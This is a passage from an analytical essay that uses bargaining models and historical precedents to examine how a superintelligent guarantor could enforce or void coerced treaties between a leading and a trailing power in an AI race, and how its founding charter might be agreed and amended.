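where q is the chance that a court will void the agreement. The threat pays unless q is above 90 per cent. If making it costs only 1, courts would have to catch more than 97.5 per cent of such agreements to deter it. A guarantor that caught all of them would make even the cheapest contrived threat unprofitable.

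Certainty has the opposite effect on the seller whose costs have really risen to 150. Suppose courts void every price increase with a probability of one half, whether or not the seller needed it. The seller can ask for an extra 40 instead of 20, and the buyer may still accept because it has an even chance of getting the money back. As the probability approaches one, no increase is large enough and the seller breaks the contract. A perfect enforcer that voided all bargains made under pressure would therefore prevent even the necessary bargains that are possible under an unreliable court. The more reliably a guarantor applies its rule, the more it matters that the rule distinguishes contrived threats from real warnings.

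Deterrence also depends on the leader knowing the rule before it makes a threat. If it learns only afterward that the treaty will be void, the rule comes too late to prevent the threat and may only stop the follower from escaping it by agreeing to the leader's terms. The guarantor must also keep to the rule when the follower begs for enforcement, because a leader that expected an exception for desperate followers would try to make the follower desperate.

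This objection to voiding is stronger in the race than in ordinary trade. A court that sacrifices one buyer to discourage threats may protect thousands of later buyers. But two powers may divide the long-run future only once, so there might be no later followers to benefit. Almost all the benefit would then have to come from changing what this leader did before it threatened anyone.

The rule must also cover things that the victim hands over immediately. Friedman's mugger refuses a cheque but will take cash. Similarly, a leader unable to get an enforceable promise might demand the follower's chip factories at once. Bayern notes that the law of restitution lets victims of duress recover what they have already given up. A guarantor could order the return of the factories, but it could not make the leader forget the follower's research or restore the months the follower had lost in the race.

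### When voiding helps and when it hurts

Whether voiding a coerced agreement helps the weaker party depends mainly on what the stronger party would do if it knew in advance that the agreement would not bind. The weaker party benefits if the stronger party would drop its threat or offer better terms, and suffers if the stronger party would carry out the threat. Voiding makes no difference if the two sides would sign the same terms again.

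| Case | What the other party does if the agreement will be void | Effect on the weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| "Sign or we bomb you", only to get a signature | Makes no threat | Helps |
| The same demand, after a decision to bomb anyway | Bombs, unless the guarantor stops it | Harms |
| A rescuer who would have helped anyway demands everything | Helps for a normal reward | Helps |
| A rescuer who would otherwise have left demands everything | Leaves | Harms |
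| "Sign or we build it first, as we would anyway" | Keeps racing | Harms |
| A leader plans to speed up only to gain leverage | Does not speed up | Helps |
| A leader has already sped up to gain leverage | Keeps racing | Harms |
| A leader's better adviser hides the effect of a clause | Offers clearer and better terms | Helps, if the race is still open |
| A leader adds an empty threat to terms the follower would have accepted | Signs again without the threat | None |

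In some of the harmful cases, the guarantor could do better by changing the terms. A heartless rescuer, for example, might still help for a reasonable fee. Bayern doubts that enforcing an extortionate price would encourage more rescues of this kind, because the rescuer has usually found the victim by chance and invested nothing in being there.

The case is harder if the leader has already sped up. Suppose its extra data centres raised its chance of winning from 75 to 90 per cent, which cut the follower's predicted share from 2,640 units to 1,150. Voiding the treaty now would leave the follower with a gamble worth 2.5. The guarantor could instead enforce a treaty that gave the follower 2,640 units, the share it would have had if the leader had not sped up. The leader would still prefer its 7,360 units to racing, and would have gained nothing by speeding up. This would deter the leader from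 speeding up without harming the follower, but only if the guarantor could work out how the race would have gone at the slower pace.

Sometimes the weaker party is the one making the threat. When the leader is certain to win the race, for example, the follower gets its 2,550 units only because it can still attack. International law does not normally let a state attack a rival for being ahead in research. If a guarantor voided every treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force, the leader could therefore sign, win the race in safety and then have the follower's share cancelled. A follower that foresaw this would have to choose between attacking at once and accepting almost nothing.

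## Terms that limit the harm of an unfair bargain

A guarantor could limit what any treaty can do, however the parties came to sign it. Enforcing every treaty would reward threats, and cancelling every treaty made under pressure could leave the follower with almost nothing. For a similar reason, many countries cap the interest lenders may charge. The cap protects desperate borrowers without anyone having to ask how desperate each one was, but it also means some people cannot borrow at all.

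### Treaties that end or come up for review

The simplest limit is an expiry date. Forethought suggests that a first treaty might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that time. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that any major new law or institution lapse unless people renew it. The period could be measured in years or, since AI may make events happen much faster, in computation.

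Forethought gives the example of the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve governments signed without knowing what Antarctica's resources were worth. The promise of a review after 30 years may have made agreement possible. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) let any country with a vote call a review conference from 1991 onwards, but it set no expiry date. A majority at the conference could approve an amendment, but every voting country had to ratify it. If they had not all done so within two years, any member could give notice and leave two years later.

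This gave unhappy members a slow way to leave, but only after a majority had backed some change. In a treaty between two powers, a majority means both of them, so the leader could keep the follower in the treaty by voting against every change.

No member of the Antarctic Treaty used the review that became available in 1991. *Polar Prospects*, an American government study from shortly before then, argued that the date probably mattered less than some people suggested, but that it was worth having mining rules in place by then for the sake of appearances. The members reaffirmed the treaty in 1991, according to *Antarctic nations reaffirm Treaty after 30 years* (1991), and also agreed to ban mining. A voting member can ask for a review of the ban from 2048, though many people wrongly believe the ban expires then. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic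 environmental protection* (2016) explains that a change could take effect only if all 26 countries that had a vote when the ban was adopted accepted it. Such a review does little for a party that wants to escape bad terms, because any one of those countries could block the change.

A true expiry date has the opposite weakness, because a treaty can end when both sides might have preferred to keep it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline.

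Forethought raises two objections to treaties that last for a fixed period. If one side has become stronger by the time of renewal, the new treaty will favor that side more. And if both sides know when the treaty ends, they may race to improve their bargaining positions before then, and the treaty may collapse early.

The first objection is serious for the follower. Suppose it signs for 1,150 units when the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the race will resume if the treaty ends without a successor. When the treaty ends, the leader's chance is equally likely to be 81 or 99 per cent. Nash's rule would give the follower about 2,055 units in the first case and 150 in the second. On the logarithmic scale, that gamble is worth about 555 guaranteed units to the follower, less than half of what a permanent treaty would give it. The leader loses almost nothing from the gamble, because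 its share only varies between about 7,945 and 9,850 units. An expiry date would therefore hurt a follower whose treaty reflected its chance of winning, but help one that had signed for 3 units because the leader dictated terms, provided the leader could not dictate them again.

Renegotiation can reduce the stronger party's power. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), these gave the Americans 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that they would keep a majority. In return for getting these terms quickly, the Americans promised to renegotiate. The 1973 agreements capped their vote at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from an American company.

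But the United States needed other countries to build or host ground stations, and it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. A leader with machines to do its work might need nothing from the follower.

Rules about what each side may do between treaties can matter more than the date. While the Antarctic Treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim to territory, but countries did not have to give up their existing claims. Suppose the leader and follower divide only 100 units at first, 88.5 to 11.5, and a guarantor stops either from claiming the rest until they agree on how to divide it. If talks fail, each keeps what it has, so the predicted final split is about 5,840 to 4,160. The leader would foresee this and try to settle everything at once. The freeze would also have to outlast the first treaty, or the race would start again.

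Ordinary laws with expiry dates can still become permanent. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes how legislators can win over opponents by promising an honest review later, but then the politics change or the review leaves out critical information. A guarantor would at least stop enforcing a treaty on the agreed date.

### Caps on what a party can sign away

Forethought's preferred safeguard for private deals about the future is a cap on how much anyone can stake. If the cap were, say, 10 per cent of a person's eventual claim on future resources, even a very foolish deal would do limited damage.

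In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, without anyone having to threaten them. A small number of insiders became extremely rich. Limiting each person to selling 10 per cent would have left them with most of their shares, but it would also have stopped a hungry family from selling the rest to buy food.

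The cap can work only after someone decides what each side owns. A Russian voucher came with a definite claim, but the follower's claim is harder to define. If each power has a right to half of the 10,000 units, the follower could sign away at most 500 and would keep at least 4,500. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning would accept the other 5,500, since racing is worth only 3,981 to it. But if the follower's claim is only what it could expect from the race, 2.5 units, the cap protects almost nothing.

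Even on the generous view, the cap can prevent a treaty the follower needs. If the leader's chance of winning is above about 93.5 per cent, the leader would rather race than accept 5,500 units. The cap would also have to apply to all of the follower's treaties together, because a power that signed away a tenth of its remaining claim in each of ten treaties would have only 35 per cent left.

Forethought also mentions capping what any one owner can hold. A cap avoids the question of what the follower originally owned, but someone would have to decide how much one power may hold.

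### Minimums that nobody can sign away

Courts will not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, even if he signed it freely and for a good price. They don't need to ask about his state of mind or the buyer's conduct. An employee who has promised to work for five years may have to pay damages for leaving early, but a court will not normally order him to keep working. John Stuart Mill defended the rule against slavery contracts by arguing that people who sell themselves give up the freedom that justifies letting them make their own choices.

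The rule against enforcing slavery contracts works partly because slavery is also illegal without a contract. If people could still capture others and keep them by force, refusing to enforce the prisoners' promises might only leave them in chains, like Hobbes's captive.

The same distinction matters to the follower. Suppose the guarantor refuses to enforce any treaty that leaves a power with less than 100 units, but does not protect the loser of a race. The rule would improve a treaty in which the leader had dictated that the follower get only 3 units. But a leader more than about 99.9 per cent sure of winning would rather race than leave the follower 100 units, and the follower would end up with 1.

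Now suppose the guarantor protects those 100 units whether or not anyone signs a treaty. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, racing becomes worth about 158 units to the follower instead of 2.5, so the leader can no longer get the follower to accept 3. Under Nash's rule, the follower now gets about 1,330 units instead of 1,150. The leader also could not carry out a threat to leave the follower with 0.01 of a unit, and the guarantor would not have to decide whether the leader had made one.

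A minimum has to be worth something when the follower comes to rely on it. A government in 1700 might have guaranteed every family a horse and a supply of firewood, but most families now would have little use for either. A fixed share of all resources would keep up with changes better than a list of goods, but even a generous share might not protect a country whose neighbour controlled everything around it.

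The minimum also takes away options. For example, the follower could not offer any part of it as security for a loan. Similarly, if every state had an inalienable right to keep an army, two neighbours could never make a binding agreement to disband their armies, even if both would be richer without them.

### Signing before anyone is ahead

In Forethought's model, both sides would accept an even treaty only while the leader's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. The total gain from a treaty, beyond what the two sides need to make signing worthwhile, is

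10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

where p is the leader's chance of winning. The gain is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 at 90 per cent and 879 at 99 per cent.

Waiting therefore worsens both sides' prospects. Suppose the odds are even today, but one side will soon have a 90 per cent chance of winning and neither knows which. If they wait, each will get either 8,850 units or 1,150. That gamble is worth about 3,190 guaranteed units, much less than the 5,000 each could have now. Forethought shows more generally that the expected gain from a treaty shrinks with time, even if one side is already ahead. The side that is behind should usually offer the leader slightly better terms to settle at once, rather than wait for its luck to change.

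The two sides don't have to agree about the odds. If each is convinced that it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 3,981 units, and an even split gives both more than that. Early signing does not rule out coercion. At even odds, one side would still lose 950 units to a threat that only the other can make, but the side making the threat would not also have a large lead.

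The strongest reason for delay, and Forethought's main worry, is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. They might give up resources they could not imagine wanting, and later think of many good uses for them. The powers that traded away the galaxy in Neyman's treaty of 1700 would have made this mistake.

An even split depends less on what the parties know than that treaty did. The powers of 1700 traded something they understood for something they didn't, but two powers that agree to halve whatever they find don't need to know what it is worth. Forethought also suggests that early deals could settle who owns resources but not how they will be used, which would leave many of the hardest questions for later.

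The two powers might still regret dividing the universe at all. In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), a reader, OscarD, worries that two separate camps would threaten each other or waste resources in competition. He would rather they built one superintelligence together and gave each side some influence over it. Another reader, Michael Dickens, thinks that powers able to cooperate this well should first agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. That would also help keep either side from pulling ahead.

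On balance, the model supports signing an even division early if the two powers can trust whatever will enforce it. The case for trading the distant future for something useful today is much weaker.

### Letting a later judge cancel the deal

Forethought also suggests that the parties could let an agreed future AI model cancel their deal if it found that one party had seriously misjudged the terms, given what that party could have known at the time. Such a clause could cover much more than the law of duress does.

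The parties would have to choose the judge before it existed. For private bets on moral questions, Forethought imagines that both sides would pick a developer they roughly trusted, agree on the wording of the question and when to ask it, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. Two rival powers could try this, but if one were far ahead, it might own the only laboratory able to build a good judge.

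The judge would also have to tell a mistake from later regret. Buying fire insurance is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. Likewise, if two powers with even odds of winning a race agree to split the future evenly, and one later becomes certain that it would have won, this does not show that the treaty was a mistake. A judge that let that side cancel would destroy the insurance both sides wanted. Even a 10 per cent risk of such a cancellation would lower the treaty's value to each side from 5,000 units to about 3,380, assuming the race would by then have an obvious winner.

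The judge could look only at records from before the signing, without learning what happened afterward. This would reduce hindsight bias, but a capable adviser could tailor those records to influence the judge.

Such a clause helps a follower whose weak adviser misunderstood a sentence in the treaty. It does much less for a follower that signed under threat, which may have understood its position perfectly and chosen the best option it had. To help that follower, the standard would have to cover coercion as well as error, and the future model would then have to judge whether the follower had consented freely. By that time the leader might also be certain to win any new race, so cancelling the treaty could leave the follower with nothing.

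The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, also replying to the post, suggests giving the future judge a larger role. The parties would agree only on the general principles of the exchange, and wiser people or systems would later work out fair terms. This avoids the choice between a bad treaty and no treaty. But "divide resources fairly" and "divide resources according to each side's chance of winning" would produce very different results, so the powers would still have to bargain over the principles. A leader sure of getting 8,850 units might also see little reason to let a future judge decide.

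### Banning extortion and early claims to space

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes banning some kinds of bargain, including extortion. In the model, the ban would help the follower only modestly. When the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, removing its threat to ruin the follower raises the follower's share by 370 units, while the leader's head start reduces it by 3,850 units.

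Extortion is also hard to define. America's threat to publish drawings of Muhammad is much like blackmail, which can combine acts that are each lawful on their own. A person may usually publish a true secret and may ask for money, but may not demand money for keeping quiet.

Elhauge uses his test for contrived threats to explain a case between governments. Congress had threatened to end the states' existing funding for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, unless they expanded it. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled this threat unconstitutional. Elhauge argues that it was contrived because Congress would never have ended the existing programme if it had been unable to make the threat.

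Forethought distinguishes trades from threats differently. Both sides of a trade can agree that the deal made the world no worse, but the target of a threat may disagree. A follower could also think that the race had made the world worse. A leader that was going to race anyway would pass Elhauge's test, so the two definitions could give opposite answers in the most important case.

The second ban covers early claims to space. *How to Make the Future Better* gives two reasons for delaying such claims. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow its rivals without attacking them. Also, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, and the first division of them might last a very long time.

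The essay suggests bans, a rule that other countries must approve each claim, or limits that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. A new treaty could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system.

Delaying new claims would help the follower far more than banning extortion, because the predicted split is even when neither side can claim anything new alone. Forethought has discussed whether the United States might use its lead in launch capacity to lock its rivals out of space. The country could have around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is flying.

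A reader of the night-watchman post thought the ban unnecessary because today's space powers would ignore an English claim from 1700. That is a good reply if old claims fade with time, but a guarantor would keep enforcing them.

Neyman has not worked out how to open up parts of space over time. If opening them required everyone's consent, any power could hold out for better terms while the resources went unused. A ban on ownership might also do little if a country could send machines to use resources without formally claiming them.

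### How the rules compare

The shares in the table assume that the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, except under the early treaty, which the two sides sign at even odds. At 90 per cent, the follower would get 1,150 units without any of these rules.

| Rule | Follower's share | Judgement of consent | What it could cost the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty expires and the race may resume | Worth about 555 | None | Lasting security |
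| The first treaty divides 100 units and nobody may claim the rest | About 4,160 | None | Quick access to more resources |
| The follower can sign away only 10% of a half share | 4,500 | Moved to who owns what | Any treaty, if it is far behind |
| The loser of the race always keeps 100 units | About 1,330 | None | Deals that pledge the minimum |
| The powers sign an even split early | 5,000 | None | The chance of a larger share |
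| A later model can cancel the treaty | 1,150 if the treaty stands | Moved to the model | Treaties the leader would sign only if they were final |
| Extortion is illegal | 1,150 instead of 780 | Required | Some useful pressure of its own |
| Nobody may claim space without agreement | 5,000 | Moved to who owns what | Early sales of distant resources |

An expiry date or a guaranteed minimum can work without any investigation of how the follower came to sign. A cap or a ban on early claims also avoids that investigation, but it does so by fixing in advance what each side is entitled to, and that choice can affect the outcome more than any ruling about threats. The ban on extortion requires the fullest judgement of whether the follower consented freely, yet in this example it prevents only a small part of the follower's loss.

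The rules a follower should want also depend on how far behind it is. If it is far behind, a strict cap could rule out the only treaty available, and an expiry date could expose it to even worse terms. A guaranteed minimum is less risky if it protects the follower even without a treaty. But the leader would have little reason to grant one after pulling ahead, so the powers would probably have to agree on it before the race had a clear favourite.

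## The agreement that creates the enforcer

Expiry dates, minimum shares and bans on extortion can protect the follower only once they are in the guarantor's instructions. The powers building the guarantor would have to agree on those instructions in a founding charter, before the guarantor existed to stop either side from making threats. Like Hobbes's weaker prince, the follower would have to make the best peace it could.

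An unfair charter could do harm through every later agreement, because it determines which of them are valid, whereas an unfair fishing treaty mostly harms fishermen. If the leader used a blockade to obtain a charter that permits blockades, the guarantor would then enforce any later agreements the leader obtained by blockade.

### What the leader would refuse

The follower would like the charter to contain a strict rule about consent. But the leader can refuse to build the guarantor, and it will do so if it expects less from the charter than from racing alone. In Forethought's model, a leader whose chance of winning is p needs at least 10^(4p) of the 10,000 units, so the most that any rule can secure for the follower is

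10,000 − 10^(4p)

This comes to 6,019 units if the leader's chance is 90 per cent, 880 if it is 99 per cent and 92 if it is 99.9 per cent.

The follower may well get less than this maximum. At 90 per cent, the leader would accept a rule that led to an even split if the only alternative were no charter. But it could expect about 8,850 units under a charter without the rule, so it would try to keep the rule out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models an AI treaty as a choice between cooperating and racing, suggests that a follower could offer concessions to a leader that doesn't want an equal agreement. An obvious concession would be to drop a strict rule about consent.

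The leader's minimum depends on more than its lead. The table shows how other factors would change that minimum for a leader with a 99 per cent chance of winning, based on new calculations from the same model.

| Assumption | Least the leader would accept | Most a rule could secure for the follower |
|---|---|---|
| The basic model | 9,120 | 880 |
| Each extra unit is worth as much as the last | 9,900 | 100 |
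| Each tenfold increase matters a tenth as much as the one before | 99 | 9,901 |
| The follower could cut the leader's chance to 90% by sabotage | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| One race in ten ends in a catastrophe as bad as losing | 3,664 | 6,336 |

Attitudes to risk make the largest difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. A government that mainly wanted to avoid ruin would accept almost any rule, while one that wanted as many galaxies as possible would accept very few.

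The follower can gain leverage by threatening sabotage, but a strict rule about consent would probably forbid such threats. The follower might then have to make an improper threat to get a charter that bans them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that countries outside the leading AI project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or launch strikes. It therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

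A shared danger helps the follower without requiring it to threaten anyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a game in which an agreement is stable if cheating gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, racing carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance. If defeat is worth nothing and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a side with an 80 per cent chance of winning would join if winning were less than about 1.4 times as good as keeping that balance.

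The leader may also be unsure how far ahead it is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that the incentives to sign may depend sensitively on that gap. But in Forethought's model, doubt about the odds reduces the leader's demands only if it lowers the leader's average estimate of them. A leader that thinks its chance is equally likely to be 81 or 99 per cent should demand as much as one that is sure it is 90 per cent.

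A leader's moral concern for the follower may help less than one would expect. If a leader with a 99 per cent chance of winning gave the follower's welfare a little over 7 per cent as much weight as its own, it would prefer an even split to a race that left the loser with 1 unit. But a leader that cared this much would not leave the loser with 1 unit, since it could win and then share whatever it thought right. It would have a good reason to accept a strict rule only if it doubted that its successors would be as generous.

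### Buying signatures with other people's rights

The founders could also persuade a reluctant power to join by leaving something it wants outside the guarantor's protection. The exception for Taiwan that Neyman reluctantly allows would work this way.

Under such an exception, the watchman would not intervene if China invaded. Depending on the wording, it might also have to stop the United States from defending Taiwan, since that would mean attacking Chinese forces. Taiwan could then be worse off than it is today, when China has to allow for the possibility of American help. Taiwan would bear the harm from a trade in which China got the exception and the other powers got China's signature.

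Neyman compares this with the making of the US Constitution, when the states disagreed about the slave trade and about how many votes each should have. They compromised because a wide range of deals was better for them than no union. In *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, Madison recorded how openly the southern delegates stated their terms. John Rutledge of South Carolina said that religion and humanity had nothing to do with the matter, and that the real question was whether the southern states would join. Roger Sherman of Connecticut disapproved of the slave trade but preferred to let the southern states import slaves rather than lose those states.

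The delegates barred Congress from ending the slave trade for 20 years. Teaching American History notes that they also required the return of enslaved people who escaped to another state.

James Wilson of Pennsylvania suspected that the southern delegates were bluffing. Some of them had said that their states would probably stop importing slaves anyway, and Wilson argued that in that case the states would never refuse to join just because Congress might ban the imports. General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney then admitted that South Carolina would not stop soon. A guarantor applying Elhauge's test would have had to work out whether the southern states would really have stayed out, which the delegates never learned because they gave in.

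Hugh Williamson of North Carolina said he opposed slavery but, according to the National Park Service, thought it more humane to keep South Carolina and Georgia in the union as slave-trading states than to exclude them. He may have been right, since excluding those states would not have freed anyone. But the people who suffered under the compromise had no delegate to say whether they agreed to it. The comparison supports Neyman's hope that the major powers could find a deal, but it gives little reason to expect that the deal would be just.

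The founders of the United Nations faced a similar demand in 1945. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) describes how the great powers insisted that there would be no organisation without their veto. When smaller states objected, US senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft charter in front of them to show what defeating the veto would mean. He also described the United States' no-deal outcome, remarking that it could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia.

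Some demands were less firm than they sounded. On 1 June, the Soviet foreign minister announced that the veto must apply even to discussing a dispute. Five days later, Stalin called the issue insignificant and dropped the demand. Founders have good reason to exaggerate how readily they would walk out, so the other side may give up protections it could have kept.

### People who never bargained

Two powers could build a guarantor without asking anyone else. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would begin with an executive council of only the United States and China. The council might later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI.

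Small states could still gain a great deal. According to the proposal to build guarantees into chips, they could trust a strong state's promises about AI if even the strongest state could not easily abandon the agreement. The proposal would also limit the rules to security matters on which there is consensus, so that no state could use the rules for its own political ends.

Even if the founders all agree, others affected by the rules may not. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. An enforcer that stopped anyone from building a rival superintelligence would in practice bind every state, including those that had refused to sign.

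*AGI and World Government* argues that global democracy is an unlikely alternative because the United States would have to give up too much power. Most of those affected would have no vote even then, it adds, since they are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters would increase the diversity of values far more than expanding from a hundred million to eight billion. That may well be true, but it does not show that the billions left out have consented.

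Some small states have leverage before the guarantor exists. Forethought notes that countries could threaten to withhold parts needed to make chips, and Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Such a state should ask for protection in the charter, because its leverage might be worth very little once the guarantor is running.

Citizens of the founding powers might not be much better placed. If AI systems negotiated the settlement and were loyal to the two countries' leaders rather than to the countries themselves, the leaders could use their hard power to divide the future between themselves at everyone else's expense. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that almost all Americans might now agree that no small group should seize complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could seize control, the people in that position will have more reason to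 resist any limits.

Later generations would inherit the charter as they would any other treaty. They would also inherit its definition of coercion, which they would have to use in any complaint about how their ancestors came to sign it.

### If the guarantor could judge its own charter

Suppose the follower signed the charter under a blockade and later asks the guarantor to set it aside. If the guarantor is allowed to do so, the leader cannot be sure of keeping what it was promised. If the guarantor is not allowed to, the follower has no remedy for the original threat, even with clear proof of it.

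The first problem is less serious if the charter limits what the guarantor may change. If the guarantor can do no more than replace an unfair division with an even one, a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning would still sign, because even 5,000 units are worth more to it than racing. A leader with a 99 per cent chance would expect 9,850 units if the charter stood, and would sign only if the chance of an even split were no more than about 11 per cent. Review is therefore feasible when the lead is modest but may be impossible when it is overwhelming.

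Without such a limit, the guarantor could rewrite its own duties whenever it found fault with the founders' consent. The follower could not rely on that charter either, because the guarantor might later decide that the leader had been the victim.

The charter's definition of coercion could not settle whether the charter itself was coerced, just as an agreed list of forbidden pressures could not show that the parties had agreed to the list freely. A rule in the charter that cancelled every agreement signed by a power losing a race would also cancel the charter.

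South Africa partly solved this problem in the 1990s. The parties negotiating the end of apartheid first agreed on 34 principles, and an elected assembly then wrote a constitution that a new court had to check against them. The court rejected the first version in September 1996 and approved a revised one that December. Two powers could similarly agree on principles before either was ahead and let a judge check the charter against them. But one party might still have accepted the principles under pressure. In South Africa, the parties negotiated them while the old government still controlled the army.

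Human founders have often escaped a bad charter by ignoring its rules. The Articles of Confederation, America's first constitution, required every state to approve an amendment, but the new Constitution took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, though only among those states. A guarantor built to enforce the Articles would have prevented the Constitution from taking effect without unanimous approval.

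### Who could block a change

Neyman would require a consensus of major powers for any amendment. This would protect the follower from changes it hadn't agreed to, but it would also let the leader keep any advantage it had extorted. The follower would have a say only if it remained a major power, and a small state would have none.

The UN Charter shows that widening a vote can achieve little if the strongest members keep a veto. The United Nations' *Chapter XVIII* requires two thirds of the members to ratify any amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. States have used this procedure to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council. But the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* confirms that the enlarged Security Council still needs the agreement of all five permanent members on all non-procedural matters.

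Justin Haner says in Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* that smaller states accepted the veto on condition that a conference would review the Charter within ten years. The Charter promised only a vote on whether to hold one, and no such conference has ever met. The permanent members cannot veto the decision to call a conference, but any one of them can block the changes it recommends. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, calls the prospect of amendment bleak but thinks a conference could still put public pressure on the five permanent members. Such pressure might have less effect on a leader that no longer needed anyone's help.

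A right to leave would give the follower another way out. State Department minutes from 1945 record that small states wanted one because the great powers could veto amendments. An American official asked who would decide whether a state had just grounds to leave. Finke recommends that a treaty limiting AI allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. If a guarantor's charter did the same, the leader could wait until it was sure of winning and then give notice, while a follower that left would lose the guarantor's protection.

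The founders could instead ask people to ratify the charter later, when they are freer to refuse. George Mason of Virginia wanted something like this at the Constitutional Convention in 1787. According to Madison's notes, Mason said it was improper to tell the people to "take this or nothing" and supported a second convention to consider their amendments. Charles Pinckney replied that delegates from quarrelling states would never agree, and every state voted against the idea.

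Ratification also means little if refusing is too harmful to the party being asked. Rhode Island had still not ratified the US Constitution in May 1790, when the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with the state. It ratified within two weeks, by 34 votes to 32. If the guarantor kept enforcing its charter whether or not people ratified it, the leader could ignore a refusal, but if a refusal shut the guarantor down, the follower might vote yes only to avoid another race.

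The end of a concession is harder to block if the agreement sets a date for it. The Constitution protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808, and Congress banned the import of enslaved people from the first day it could. The ban needed only an ordinary law, so South Carolina could not veto it. The small states obtained a promise with no end date, that no state would lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, and it still stands. The clause requiring the return of people who escaped slavery had no end date either, and it took a civil war to end slavery.

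The follower might therefore do better to demand an end date for the leader's worst terms than a right to have them reviewed. An end date would not suit every concession. For example, an exception for Taiwan that lasted twenty years would give China a deadline for invading.
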